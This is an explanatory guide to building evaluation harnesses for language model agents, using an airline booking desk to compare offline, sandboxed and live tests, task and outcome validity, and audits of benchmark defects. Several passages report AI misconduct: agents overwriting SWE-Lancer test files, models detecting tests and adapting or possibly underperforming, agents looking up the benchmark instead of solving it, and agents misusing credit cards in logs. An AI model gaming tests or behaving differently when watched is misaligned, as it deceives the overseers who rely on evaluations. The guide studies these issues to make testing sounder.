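# Designing evaluation harnesses for language model agents: offline and interactive testing

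## What an agent evaluation consists of

An agent evaluation tests how well a language model carries out a task by taking actions. An agent is a language model combined with software that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as a search, a mouse click or a change to a database, and feeds the results back to the model. The tester gives the agent a task, some tools and an environment to act in, lets it work for many steps, and then scores what happened. Companies run these tests before they let an agent write code or deal with customers, and researchers run them to compare models.

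An airline might use an agent for customer service. When a customer asks to move a booking to another flight, the agent has a written policy to follow and tools for searching flights, editing the booking and handing the customer over to a person. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated such a service desk in *τ-bench*, with 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses the airline desk from the successor test, τ²-bench, and adds a tool that can show the customer a form in place of a typed question.

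The τ-bench policy is as fiddly as a real one. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. Customers on ordinary economy tickets may switch flights if the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same, but those on basic economy tickets may not switch at all. The agent should hand over to a person only when its tools can't handle the request. The editing tool does not check the rules on switching flights, so the software won't stop an agent that tries to move a basic economy customer.

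### The agent loop

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Suppose the customer holds an ordinary economy ticket and wants an earlier flight on the same day. The software around the model sends it the policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message, which together form the model's first observation. The model replies with an action, here a request to look up the reservation. The software extracts the request from the model's text, executes it, and adds the reservation returned by the database to what the model has already received. The model then searches for flights, gets a list, and writes to the customer with the new flight and the price. It waits for the customer to agree before calling the editing tool, which changes a record in the database.

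The loop repeats until a stopping rule applies. In τ-bench, a run ends when the customer closes the conversation or the agent has taken 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, write the same loop down for websites. At step *t* the environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on, is in some state *s*ₜ. The agent chooses an action *a*ₜ on the basis of the task, the current observation *o*ₜ and all its earlier actions and observations. A transition function *T* then fixes what comes next:

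*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

and the agent receives a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁. State and observation are different things. At the service desk the state includes the entire database, and the agent only ever gets the records that a tool call returns.

In WebArena, the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which an action determines only the probability of each possible next state. The airline desk has elements of both. Its database is ordinary code that behaves the same way every time, but the customer is a simulated user, played by a second language model that may word the same request differently in each run. Partly for that reason, an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in another.

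*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats the loop as what distinguishes an agent. An automation script that runs fixed steps regardless of the results is not an agent, and neither is a model that just answers a single question.

### Why an answer key falls short

Older tests of language models paired each question with a stored answer and counted the matches. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) defend this format for tasks such as translation and classification, where the question and answer together contain nearly everything a grader needs. They also note that the format makes models easy to compare and that anyone can repeat the tests.

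In a customer service task, the agent's last message may tell the customer that the flight has changed while the database still holds the old one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses almost the same case to distinguish the transcript of a run from its outcome, which depends on whether the reservation exists. An agent may also make the right change without asking for the customer's required confirmation. The database is then correct, and only the record of the steps shows the breach. The τ-bench grader would pass such a run, as Yao and colleagues concede. Mistakes can also affect later steps. If the agent gets the date wrong in its first search, everything after that relies on the wrong list of flights, unless the agent notices and searches again. An answer key that stores only one answer cannot record the mistake or the recovery.

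Length alone does not create this problem. Xuan and colleagues call a test interactive when what the system encounters next depends at least partly on what it did before, and when that dependence matters to the evaluation. A single tool call can meet this definition if its result changes what follows, but a ten-turn chat does not if the tester wrote the prompts in advance.

### The parts of an evaluation

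An evaluation of the airline agent needs seven things.

- The task sets the goal and the standard for success. An airline task in τ-bench holds an instruction for the simulated user, which the agent never sees, and the database changes that a correct run should make. Its writers worded each instruction so that the policy allows only one final state of the database.
- The environment is the booking database, the code that reads and edits it, and the customer.
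- The agent harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts, the tool descriptions, the memory of earlier steps and the stopping rules, and it contains the parser that turns the model's text into tool calls. Many papers call it a scaffold.
- The resource budget limits time, steps, memory, processors and tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Costs differ a lot between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) put 14 models through the same 50 airline tasks in the same agent harness, and the bill came to $10.73 for DeepSeek V3 and $180.49 for Claude Opus 4.1. A cap on spending would bind one of these long before the other.
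- The grader decides whether the run succeeded. It may be code, a model or a person. In τ-bench it is code that compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. Both checks must pass.
- The run controller starts each run from the same state, enforces the budget, repeats runs and collects the results.
- The logs hold the trajectory, which is the full sequence of observations and actions in a run, along with the final state, the cost and the versions of all the software.

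A tool has parts in both the environment and the agent harness. For example, the function that edits a booking is part of the environment. The description of that function given to the model and the parser that accepts or rejects a slightly malformed call are part of the agent harness.

Engineers also use "harness" for the software that runs the test. This evaluation harness loads the tasks, runs the agents, applies the grader and stores the logs. The airline would keep the agent harness after launch, because the model cannot access bookings without it, but would not use the evaluation harness to serve customers. When a team reports that it "changed the harness", readers need to know which one, because changing the agent harness changes the agent itself and not just the test.

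A score therefore measures a model and an agent harness working together, as Anthropic points out. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that when two models get different scores, the cause may be the agent harness or the environment rather than either model.

### Offline, sandboxed and live tests

Testers can make very different arrangements for what happens after the agent acts.

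An offline evaluation tests an agent on recorded tasks without carrying out its actions. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired crowd workers to carry out tasks on 137 real websites and saved the pages together with every click, selection and typed entry. After checking, they kept 2,350 tasks. At test time the agent receives the task, one saved page and the correct earlier actions, and it proposes the next action. The grader compares the proposal with the recorded action. The next page always comes from the recording, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. Step accuracy is the share of single actions that match the recording. The method's main drawback, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge, is that an action nobody recorded counts as a failure, even if it would have led to the goal by another route.

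A sandboxed environment responds to the agent's actions, and the tester controls it, isolates it and can reset it. WebArena (Zhou et al.) is the standard example for the web. It contains working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, filled with data from real sites and packaged in containers that run the same way on any suitable machine. One of its 812 tasks requires the agent to find Pittsburgh's art museums in a copy of Wikipedia, work out an efficient route between them on a map, and write the route into a file in a code repository. The grader checks the contents of that repository, regardless of which links the agent clicked. Afterwards, a script resets the sites to their starting state.

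In a live test, the agent works on a real service that the tester does not control, such as a public website. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 public websites. They could not look into the sites' databases, so at least two people judged each run from its screenshots and actions. Live sites also change, so tasks can go out of date. When Xue and colleagues rechecked 650 of the Mind2Web tasks less than two years after Deng and colleagues published them, 47% were impossible or had an outdated recorded solution. Pages can also vary with the tester's location. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) describes how ESPN shows or hides whole sports by location, and how visitors from the European Union may have to get past a cookie banner first. Newer live tests go beyond looking up information. *ClawBench* (2026)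 covers 144 live platforms and focuses on tasks that change something on them.

Sandboxed and live tests are both interactive evaluations, because the environment changes in response to the agent.

The word "offline" has no single agreed meaning in agent evaluation. LangChain's *Evaluation concepts* and Langfuse's *Core concepts*, the documentation of two widely used toolkits, use it for any test on a prepared dataset before release, and use "online" for scoring real traffic afterwards. By that definition, a full run through a simulated airline whose database changes with every edit can be an offline test. Research papers also disagree. Akkil and colleagues put both WebArena and Mind2Web under "sandboxed offline environments", and *WebRetriever* (2026) also classifies WebArena as offline, whereas Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, call it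 a sandboxed online environment. Even Xuan and colleagues, who define interaction with some care, list Mind2Web among tests in which the agent's actions change what it observes later, although Deng and colleagues do not score it that way. It is therefore safer to check whether an agent that takes a wrong action receives the next page of a recording or the result of its own mistake.

### The airline agent under each test

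The same request to move an economy booking to an earlier flight leaves a different record in each form of test. In the live column's example, an outside tester lets the agent change a real booking on the airline's public website.

| | Offline | Sandboxed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent works on | Saved conversations between customers and human staff, with the tool calls the staff made | A copy of the booking system with invented customers, and a simulated user | The real website and a real booking |
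| What follows an unexpected action | A mark against the agent, then the next recorded step | Whatever the database or the simulated user returns | Whatever the airline's systems do, possibly for real money |
| What the logs hold | The proposed action beside the recorded one, step by step | The whole trajectory, and the database before and after | The whole trajectory with screenshots, plus the time and place of the run |
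| What the grader can establish | Whether the agent chose to search, edit or hand over where the staff member did | Whether the right booking changed and every other record stayed the same | Whether the site shows the new flight |

Offline and sandbox tests can score the same small difference in behavior very differently. Suppose the agent looks up the customer's profile before opening the reservation, while the staff member in the recording did these in the opposite order. An offline grader that accepts only the recorded action marks the agent's first step wrong. The agent then receives the recorded history, in which the reservation is already open, and its next step matches the recording if it requests the profile again. In the sandbox, the order doesn't affect the final database, so the run passes.

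If the customer instead has a basic economy ticket, the correct response is to refuse the switch. The staff member in the recording refuses, so if the agent proposes to edit the booking, the offline log shows one mismatch, which counts the same as a harmless reordering of steps. In the sandbox, the edit goes through because the tool does not check that rule. The final database then differs from the correct one, so the run fails, and the trajectory shows at which step. On the live site, the airline's own software may well block the switch before the agent can do any harm, and the tester would then learn more about the site's safeguards than about whether the agent follows the policy.

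## Deciding what the score should show and writing tasks that can show it

Suppose the airline's agent passes 35 of 50 sandbox tasks. Someone at the company might conclude that the model is good at customer service, that this model works well in this agent harness, or that customers will get the right result about 70% of the time. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, counts checking that results support the claims made as part of the basic work. This is much easier if the tester writes down the claim before writing any tasks.

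### Three claims behind one number

A claim about a model has to hold when the software around the model changes. The tester therefore gives every model the same tasks and resource budget, and repeats the comparison in more than one agent harness, because a single harness may suit one of the models better. In one audit of Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks at a computer's command line, researchers kept the OpenAI model fixed and replaced the Codex harness with Terminus-2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points, according to *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the Hugging Face guide. The gap shrank when agents got more time per task, so the researchers attributed it more to the time limit than to ability.

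Published papers often omit the details readers need to check for this. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored how fully papers describe their own test runs. Eight agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older question-and-answer tests. The averages are rough because one person did all the scoring in a single pass, but none of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models in any form.

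A claim about a model in a given agent harness is narrower and easier to support. The tester records the exact versions of the model and harness and makes sure the tasks cover the kind of work the claim is about. Such a claim is enough for an airline choosing between two finished agents, since it will use the model and harness together.

A claim about a product in use has the most requirements. The tasks must come in the proportions in which customers bring them, including routine ones, and the test has to include real customers, the airline's own safeguards and the staff who take over when the agent gives up. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had no curated set of tasks with expected results and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different customers get different versions. In the accompanying survey, only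 39% compared their agent with existing software or human staff. Without this comparison, an airline may know its agent's success rate but not whether customers would have been better off phoning its staff.

The grader also limits what a score can show. Xuan and colleagues point out that a benchmark that records whole trajectories but scores only final success supports a different claim from one that scores risk or recovery from mistakes. For example, a τ-bench score can support the claim that the booking ended up right, but not that the agent always asked the user first.

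### Construct, task and outcome validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure, such as skill at customer service. Fifty flight-change tasks may be a poor test of customer service even if each task is flawless, because they leave out other problems, such as lost bags. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark builders define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, and justify the link between the phenomenon and the benchmark.

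Researchers can also check construct validity with numbers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applies the Campbell-Fiske criterion from social science to tests of harmful model output. Two benchmarks' model rankings for the same category of harm should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings for different categories. If they don't, the scores may reflect the benchmark's style more than the harm. For the airline, refusal tasks from two independently written test sets should rank agents more similarly than refusal and flight-search tasks from the same test set do. The paper presents its results as exploratory because two benchmarks may use the same label for different things.

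*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two further conditions, which apply to single tasks. Here, *A* means "the agent has the target ability", *D* means "the agent did the task" and *P* means "the grader gave a pass".

- Task validity: *A* ⇔ *D*. An agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability.
- Outcome validity: *D* ⇔ *P*. The grader gives a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

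When both hold, a pass is evidence of the ability. Either can fail. A shortcut may let an agent do the task without the ability, or a missing tool may stop an agent that has it. The grader may also pass incorrect work or reject correct work. The definitions treat ability as all or nothing, but results vary from run to run, so in practice *A* has to mean something like "succeeds reliably".

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

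Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of defects and their own experience building tests.

Ten items concern task validity. The prompt should specify tool versions. Outside services should be available, with their rate limits under control, and the test should stop if a service fails. The tester should clear all leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment at release. Someone should verify the recorded answers and the setup, provide an automatic solver that completes each task, and investigate odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks but pass hard ones.

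Another twenty items concern outcome validity, and which ones apply depends on the type of grader. A grader that searches for a phrase should handle negation and should not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. If a model acts as judge, testers should measure how often it agrees with people. If tests grade the agent's code, testers should check the quality of those tests. A grader that compares final states should accept every correct end state and check records that the agent had no reason to touch, and the required end state should be too complex to reach by accident. The last thirteen items cover reporting, including whether known flaws are disclosed, statistical significance and comparison with simple baselines.

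The team then audited ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The team measured the effect of newly found defects in five of them.

| Benchmark | Defect | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | An agent that does nothing passes every task in which the database should stay unchanged | 38% for an idle agent |
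| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files, even though these sit in a password-protected archive | 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts empty replies on some tasks | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
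| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The KernelBench and OSWorld errors come from real agents' runs, so they show how far reported results were off. The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures show what an agent could score by exploiting the flaw or by doing nothing, and the score of an agent that does neither may be much more accurate. Still, the idle agent scored 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, so it is hard to conclude anything from the 35%.

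The τ-bench defect also shows that the two conditions can be hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues introduce it as a failure of task validity, then list it under two outcome items. Both classifications fit, depending on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave the database alone, an idle agent completes it, so the task is bad. But if the agent must recognize and refuse a forbidden request, an idle agent hasn't done the task, and the grader is bad because it passes the agent anyway.

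A benchmark's total score on the checklist is a poor guide to the size of its errors, because each item scores 1 or 0 however large the defect is. The project's website, UIUC Kang Lab's *agentic benchmarks*, gives KernelBench 44.6 out of 100 and WebArena 45.4, although the measured error in KernelBench is at least six times as large. The individual items are more useful. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, a co-author of the checklist, gives a WebArena example that readers can check, in which the grader accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the right answer was 63 minutes.

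### Writing a task

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) gives the most recent general advice. It argues that tasks should have real business or industrial value and sit within the "frontier difficulty band", that domain experts should write or specify them, and that the results should help diagnose failures instead of giving only an average.

For the airline, the natural source of tasks is past requests, chosen by the staff who handled them, with the customers' details replaced. *Screen2Bench* (2026) builds its tasks from recordings of people using software. It requires real work done from start to finish and counts near-copies only once. However, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that experts are the least likely to spell out their assumptions, because they take the context for granted.

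Wang and colleagues suggest a good test of the instruction, which is whether most of five experienced people in the field, given only the prompt, would produce something the grader accepts. A very hard task can pass as long as readers can tell what counts as success. "Move me to an earlier flight" fails if two earlier flights have seats and the grader accepts only one. With a simulated user, the task writer must also decide in advance how the customer will pay and respond to a refusal.

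The starting state needs enough detail to make mistakes possible, such as other bookings in the customer's name, full flights, and similar flight numbers. It must not contain the answer. An early version of KernelBench left correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

Next, the writer records a reference solution and runs it through the grader. The solution here is a list of tool calls that leads from the starting state to the correct final state. If it fails, either the task or the grader is broken. Screen2Bench requires at least 15 actions in each reference solution and at least five separate checks on the result. The checks must cover every intended change and confirm that the likely wrong action did not happen and that other records stayed the same.

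The right task difficulty depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Steunebrink's advice suits a comparison of leading models, since a task that all of them pass or all of them fail can't distinguish them. To support a claim about a product in use, the tasks also need to include easy requests, because customers make them. Harder tasks don't always solve the problem when scores bunch together at the top. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored runs from eight benchmarks and found that pass/fail grading causes much of the bunching. In a repeat of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests discarded.

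Some builders check difficulty by seeing whether stronger models beat weaker ones. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which uses an agent to build coding tests from a team's past code changes, accepts a benchmark only when certain models rank in the expected order. The paper acknowledges that this is circular, because a benchmark repaired until those models rank correctly may reflect their quirks instead of coding ability. It therefore also checks whether accepted benchmarks correctly rank models that weren't used to build them.

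The last step is to run control submissions, which are fake agents whose correct grade the tester knows in advance. In an example from the Hugging Face guide, the task is to fit curves to the peaks in a graphene spectrum and report a ratio that indicates defects in the material. A script that only read off the heights of the peaks, without fitting curves, got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The builders added a check on the fitted values of each peak. Zhu and colleagues caught a flaw in CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, in a similar way. Agents in trial runs kept succeeding at one kind of attack because they could reach a server directly, without attacking the website.

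### Repairing one airline task

When the user in a task asks for the forbidden basic economy switch, the agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. The task writer wants to test whether the agent looks up the ticket type and applies the rule, but an agent that never reads the request also passes.

In a repaired version, the customer has two bookings, one in ordinary economy and one in basic economy, and asks to move each to the earliest flight on its day. For the ordinary economy booking, only one flight fits that description and has a free seat. The simulated user is told to pay with the stored card, accept a refusal on either booking, and turn down any offer to cancel or upgrade. The grader checks that the ordinary economy booking is on the new flight and that every other record is unchanged.

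| Control submission | Correct grade | Original task | Repaired task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses everything without opening a booking | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Prints the whole database and stops | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Makes every change the customer requests | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Follows the reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The original task grades three of the five incorrectly. The repaired task grades all five correctly, but if it mentions the economy trip first, an agent that always changes the first booking mentioned would still pass. That agent would fail a second version with the order reversed.

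With this repair, the agent can also fail by choosing the wrong flight for the economy trip, which has nothing to do with the rule on basic economy tickets. The grader should record which booking was wrong so that the airline can count the two kinds of failure separately.

### What automated audits found in 2026

Checking every task by hand takes a long time, so Wang and colleagues used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7. It read the instructions, environment files, graders and answers for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, without running anything. It reported major defects in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. A defect was major if even an expert reader could not work out what the grader required. The rate of major defects was 14.1% for coding tasks, 20.6% for tool-use tasks and 42.2% for safety tests. It also varied a lot between benchmarks of the same kind. Among tool-use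 benchmarks, 44 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon had major defects, compared with none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench.

When reviewers checked 56 of the auditor's major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. Given the logs of past runs, the auditor found 14 of the 21 defects that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed. Logs help because some faults appear only when an agent runs. Across eight benchmarks, audits with logs flagged major defects in 8.5% more tasks on average. The auditor is accurate enough to choose which tasks a person should read first, but not to delete tasks automatically.

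Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On DABstep, which tests data analysis, the average rose by about 12.8 points. The defects in these benchmarks therefore mostly made agents look worse than they were, whereas most of the defects in the 2025 checklist audit made them look better. Some of the rise could have come from removing sound tasks, since an auditor that reads failed runs may flag tasks just because agents failed them, and dropping failed tasks always raises a score. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test against this explanation.

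The order of the models also changed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Hu found that neighboring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the error in its tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbors no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. When two agents swap places after a correction, the most likely explanation is that the benchmark never could reliably rank them.

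### When the model suspects a test

A sound task can still give a misleading score if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Oversight may also be getting harder, since the pre-release tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

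How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about ability or conduct. Ability is what an agent can do, such as finding the fare type and rebooking the right trip. Conduct is what it does when it could do otherwise, such as waiting for an explicit yes from a customer who is in a hurry.

Success on a task is fairly good evidence of ability even if the agent suspects it is being tested, because an agent that rebooks the trip correctly is able to rebook it. The exception is an agent that uses its suspicion to cheat. The logs behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* include agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test might deliberately underperform.

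An agent's suspicion that it is being tested weakens claims about conduct much more. If the agent suspects a test and waits for the customer to say yes, the tester learns that it knows the rule and can follow it, but not whether it would wait with a real customer. Bad conduct is ambiguous too, since a model may act as if an invented customer's money doesn't matter. The same leaderboard's logs show agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. Testers can't tell from these logs whether the agents would misuse a real card, but the logs do rule out any claim that the agents never misuse one, which no number of well-behaved test runs could prove.

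Testers can remove some of the giveaways, such as inconsistent records and tool responses that no real system would return. They can also compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If nearly every run mentions one, though, there are too few others to compare, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. A better check on conduct is to compare the sandbox with normal use. The airline can count how often the agent gets an explicit yes before changing a booking, both in the sandbox and in a sample of real conversations about similar requests. If the rate is clearly lower with real customers, the sandbox score should not count as evidence of how the agent treats them.

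## Testing on recorded data and how well it predicts task success

An airline can test an agent on records of its staff at work without building a copy of its booking system. The agent's proposed actions are never carried out, so there is no database to reset and no risk to real bookings. People can also record demonstrations in almost any software, whereas a realistic simulation is costly to build, as Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*. But the airline wants to know how many requests the agent would complete, and an offline test can't measure this directly because the agent never completes a request.

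### From demonstration to score

The standard recorded datasets are Mind2Web for websites and AndroidControl for phones. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents open data, tools and models for computer-using agents, compares the two. Mind2Web's tasks take 7.3 actions on average, and AndroidControl's 15,283 tasks take 5.5. AndroidControl has high-level instructions, which state the goal of a whole task, and low-level ones, which describe a single action such as clicking a named button. Researchers still use AndroidControl, and *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (October 2026), on agents that operate graphical user interfaces (GUIs), includes it among its offline tests.

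To build AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 desktop tasks, Wang and colleagues recorded people's screens, mouse movements and keystrokes. A typical task produced thousands of raw events, which software merged into about 19 actions. The software then paired each action with a screenshot from just before it happened. For clicks, it used the last distinct frame before the pointer began to move, because a frame from the moment of the click would have revealed the answer by showing the pointer already on the right button.

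At test time, the agent sees each recorded screen with the correct earlier actions, and the grader compares the action it proposes with the recorded one. In Mind2Web, a step is correct only if the agent picks the recorded page element and operation, including any text to type. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* applies similar rules to AndroidControl. A click must land inside the target's outline, typed text must match, and a scroll must go in the recorded direction. The paper also reports a looser score for clicks, which accepts any point within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded one. On a phone 1,080 pixels wide, that is about 150 pixels, enough to include a neighboring button. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to fixed distances because screen elements vary so much in size.

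Testers also have to choose how to average step scores. Suppose an agent gets both steps right in a two-step task and four steps right in an eight-step task. Averaging within each task and then across tasks gives 75%, while pooling all ten steps gives 60%. Mind2Web averages within tasks first, and Sager and colleagues found that later work mostly does the same.

Choices like these can make scores from the same dataset impossible to compare. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model built to operate screens, matched 93.0% of AndroidControl's low-level steps. Yang and colleagues got 48.5% with the same model. Qu's team left out the steps that open an app and counted only actions that both the model and the dataset support. Yang's team used 398 samples from a version of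 the dataset with corrected labels. Their prompts and software may have differed too, so we can't tell how much each choice contributed to the gap.

Step accuracy also looks much better than success on whole tasks. Strict task success is the share of tasks in which every action matches the recording. If an agent has a 90% chance of matching each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of matching all 10 steps is

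0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. Over 20 steps it falls to 12%. Real mistakes are not independent. An agent that cannot work a website's date picker may fail every step that involves one, and this concentrates its mistakes in a few tasks. Strict success is then higher than the formula predicts.

### What a recording leaves out

Most tasks can be completed in more than one way, so offline tests mark some valid actions as wrong, as with the airline agent that opened the customer's profile before the reservation. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability, because a match shows that the action was right, but a mismatch may be a mistake or a different route to the same goal. Even a match is only good evidence if the recording is correct. They estimate that roughly 20% of AndroidControl's labels have the wrong type of action or the wrong position on the screen, so the test marks correct actions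 on those steps as wrong.

A recording also contains only the states that the demonstrators reached. If the airline agent searches for the wrong date, it should next see a list of the wrong flights, but no staff member's recording includes that list, so the offline test shows it the right flights instead. Because every step starts from a position that a competent person created, step accuracy doesn't measure how the agent handles the results of its own mistakes. Qu and colleagues point out that the recorded history may also leave out the agent's own earlier reasoning, which the agent would normally be able to see.

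Testing on recorded data also gives the agent no chance to recover. When it acts in a live environment, it can notice the wrong date, go back and search again, which takes a few extra steps. Under strict scoring, the first wrong search fails the whole task. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which introduces a test of how steadily phone agents work, criticizes step matching for this and for ignoring alternative routes.

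Uncredited actions and the lack of recovery lower an agent's score, while a clean start at every step can raise it. Sager and colleagues treat strict offline success as a lower bound on real success, since an agent that matches every recorded action should also finish the task in an interactive test. This is reasonable if the software hasn't changed since the recording and the agent would behave the same way when it sees its own history instead of the recorded one. Step accuracy is neither a lower nor an upper bound on real success.

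### The same web agents on recordings and live sites

A survey by Sager and colleagues reports that the success rate of one agent, SeeAct, rose from 12% to 36% when its developers moved it from recordings to live websites. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes SeeAct, which uses the model GPT-4V to look at a screenshot, describe the next action in words, and then pick the matching page element from a list. The paper's results differ slightly from the survey's figures, and they show that the 12% score already allows one mistake per task.

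| Agent, on 90 tasks | Recordings, no mistakes | Recordings, up to one mistake | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on demonstrations | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, reading only the page's text | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with people locating the elements | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct completed 3 of the 90 recorded tasks under strict scoring and 34 on live sites. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the many workable plans that a single recording leaves out. Recovering from errors may also have helped, since in one of their examples the model noticed that a phone number had the wrong format and proposed correcting it. The two results aren't perfectly comparable because, on the live sites, a person judged success and watched for harmful actions, and the team updated dates in old tasks and replaced tasks that no longer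 worked.

For anyone choosing between agents, the change in their ranking matters more than the size of the gap. FLAN-T5-XL, a small text-only model trained on demonstrations, completed 22 recorded tasks (24.4%) with one mistake allowed, twice as many as SeeAct. On live sites it completed 8 (8.9%), while SeeAct completed 34. Training on demonstrations probably taught it the demonstrators' habits, which raise its score only when the grader compares its actions with theirs. Its results also show that even a lenient offline score is not a lower bound on live success.

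### When high step accuracy guarantees success

Yang and colleagues, who trained a family of agents called GUI-Libra on recorded steps, worked out a condition under which step accuracy does guarantee something about whole tasks:

*J* ≥ 1 − *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − *η*)

The symbols mean the following.

- *J* is the probability that the agent completes a task when it acts for itself.
- *H* is the maximum number of steps in a run.
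- *M* is the offline score: the average probability, across the recorded states, that the agent picks the recorded action.
- *η* (eta) is the average probability, across the same states, that it picks a valid action that nobody recorded.
- *C* measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. For each step and each state, divide the probability that the agent is in that state by the state's share of the recorded data. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

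The proof takes four steps.

1. Assume that a run can fail only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. The chance of failure is then no greater than the chance of an invalid action somewhere in the run.
2. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance of failure is at most the chance of an invalid action at step 1, plus the chance at step 2, and so on up to step *H*.
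3. In the recorded states, every valid action is either the recorded one or an unrecorded alternative, so the average chance of an invalid action is 1 − *M* − *η*. At any step, the agent is in each state at most *C* times as often as the recordings are. Its chance of an invalid action at that step is therefore at most *C* · (1 − *M* − *η*).
4. Adding this up over *H* steps gives 1 − *J* ≤ *H* · *C* · (1 − *M* − *η*), which rearranges into the bound.

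For a 10-step task with an offline score of 0.90 and an *η* of 0.08, the chance of an invalid action is 0.02 per step. With *C* = 1, the agent completes at least 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.80 of its tasks. With *C* = 2, the guarantee falls to 0.60. A tester who ignores the unrecorded valid actions and sets *η* to zero gets 1 − 10 × 0.10 = 0 even with *C* = 1, which guarantees nothing. The task success that a 90% step accuracy guarantees therefore depends on both *η* and *C*.

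Similarly, if steps are independent and 98% of the agent's actions are valid, the chance of 10 valid actions in a row is 82%. The earlier calculation gave 35%, and most of the apparent failure came from treating every unrecorded action as a mistake.

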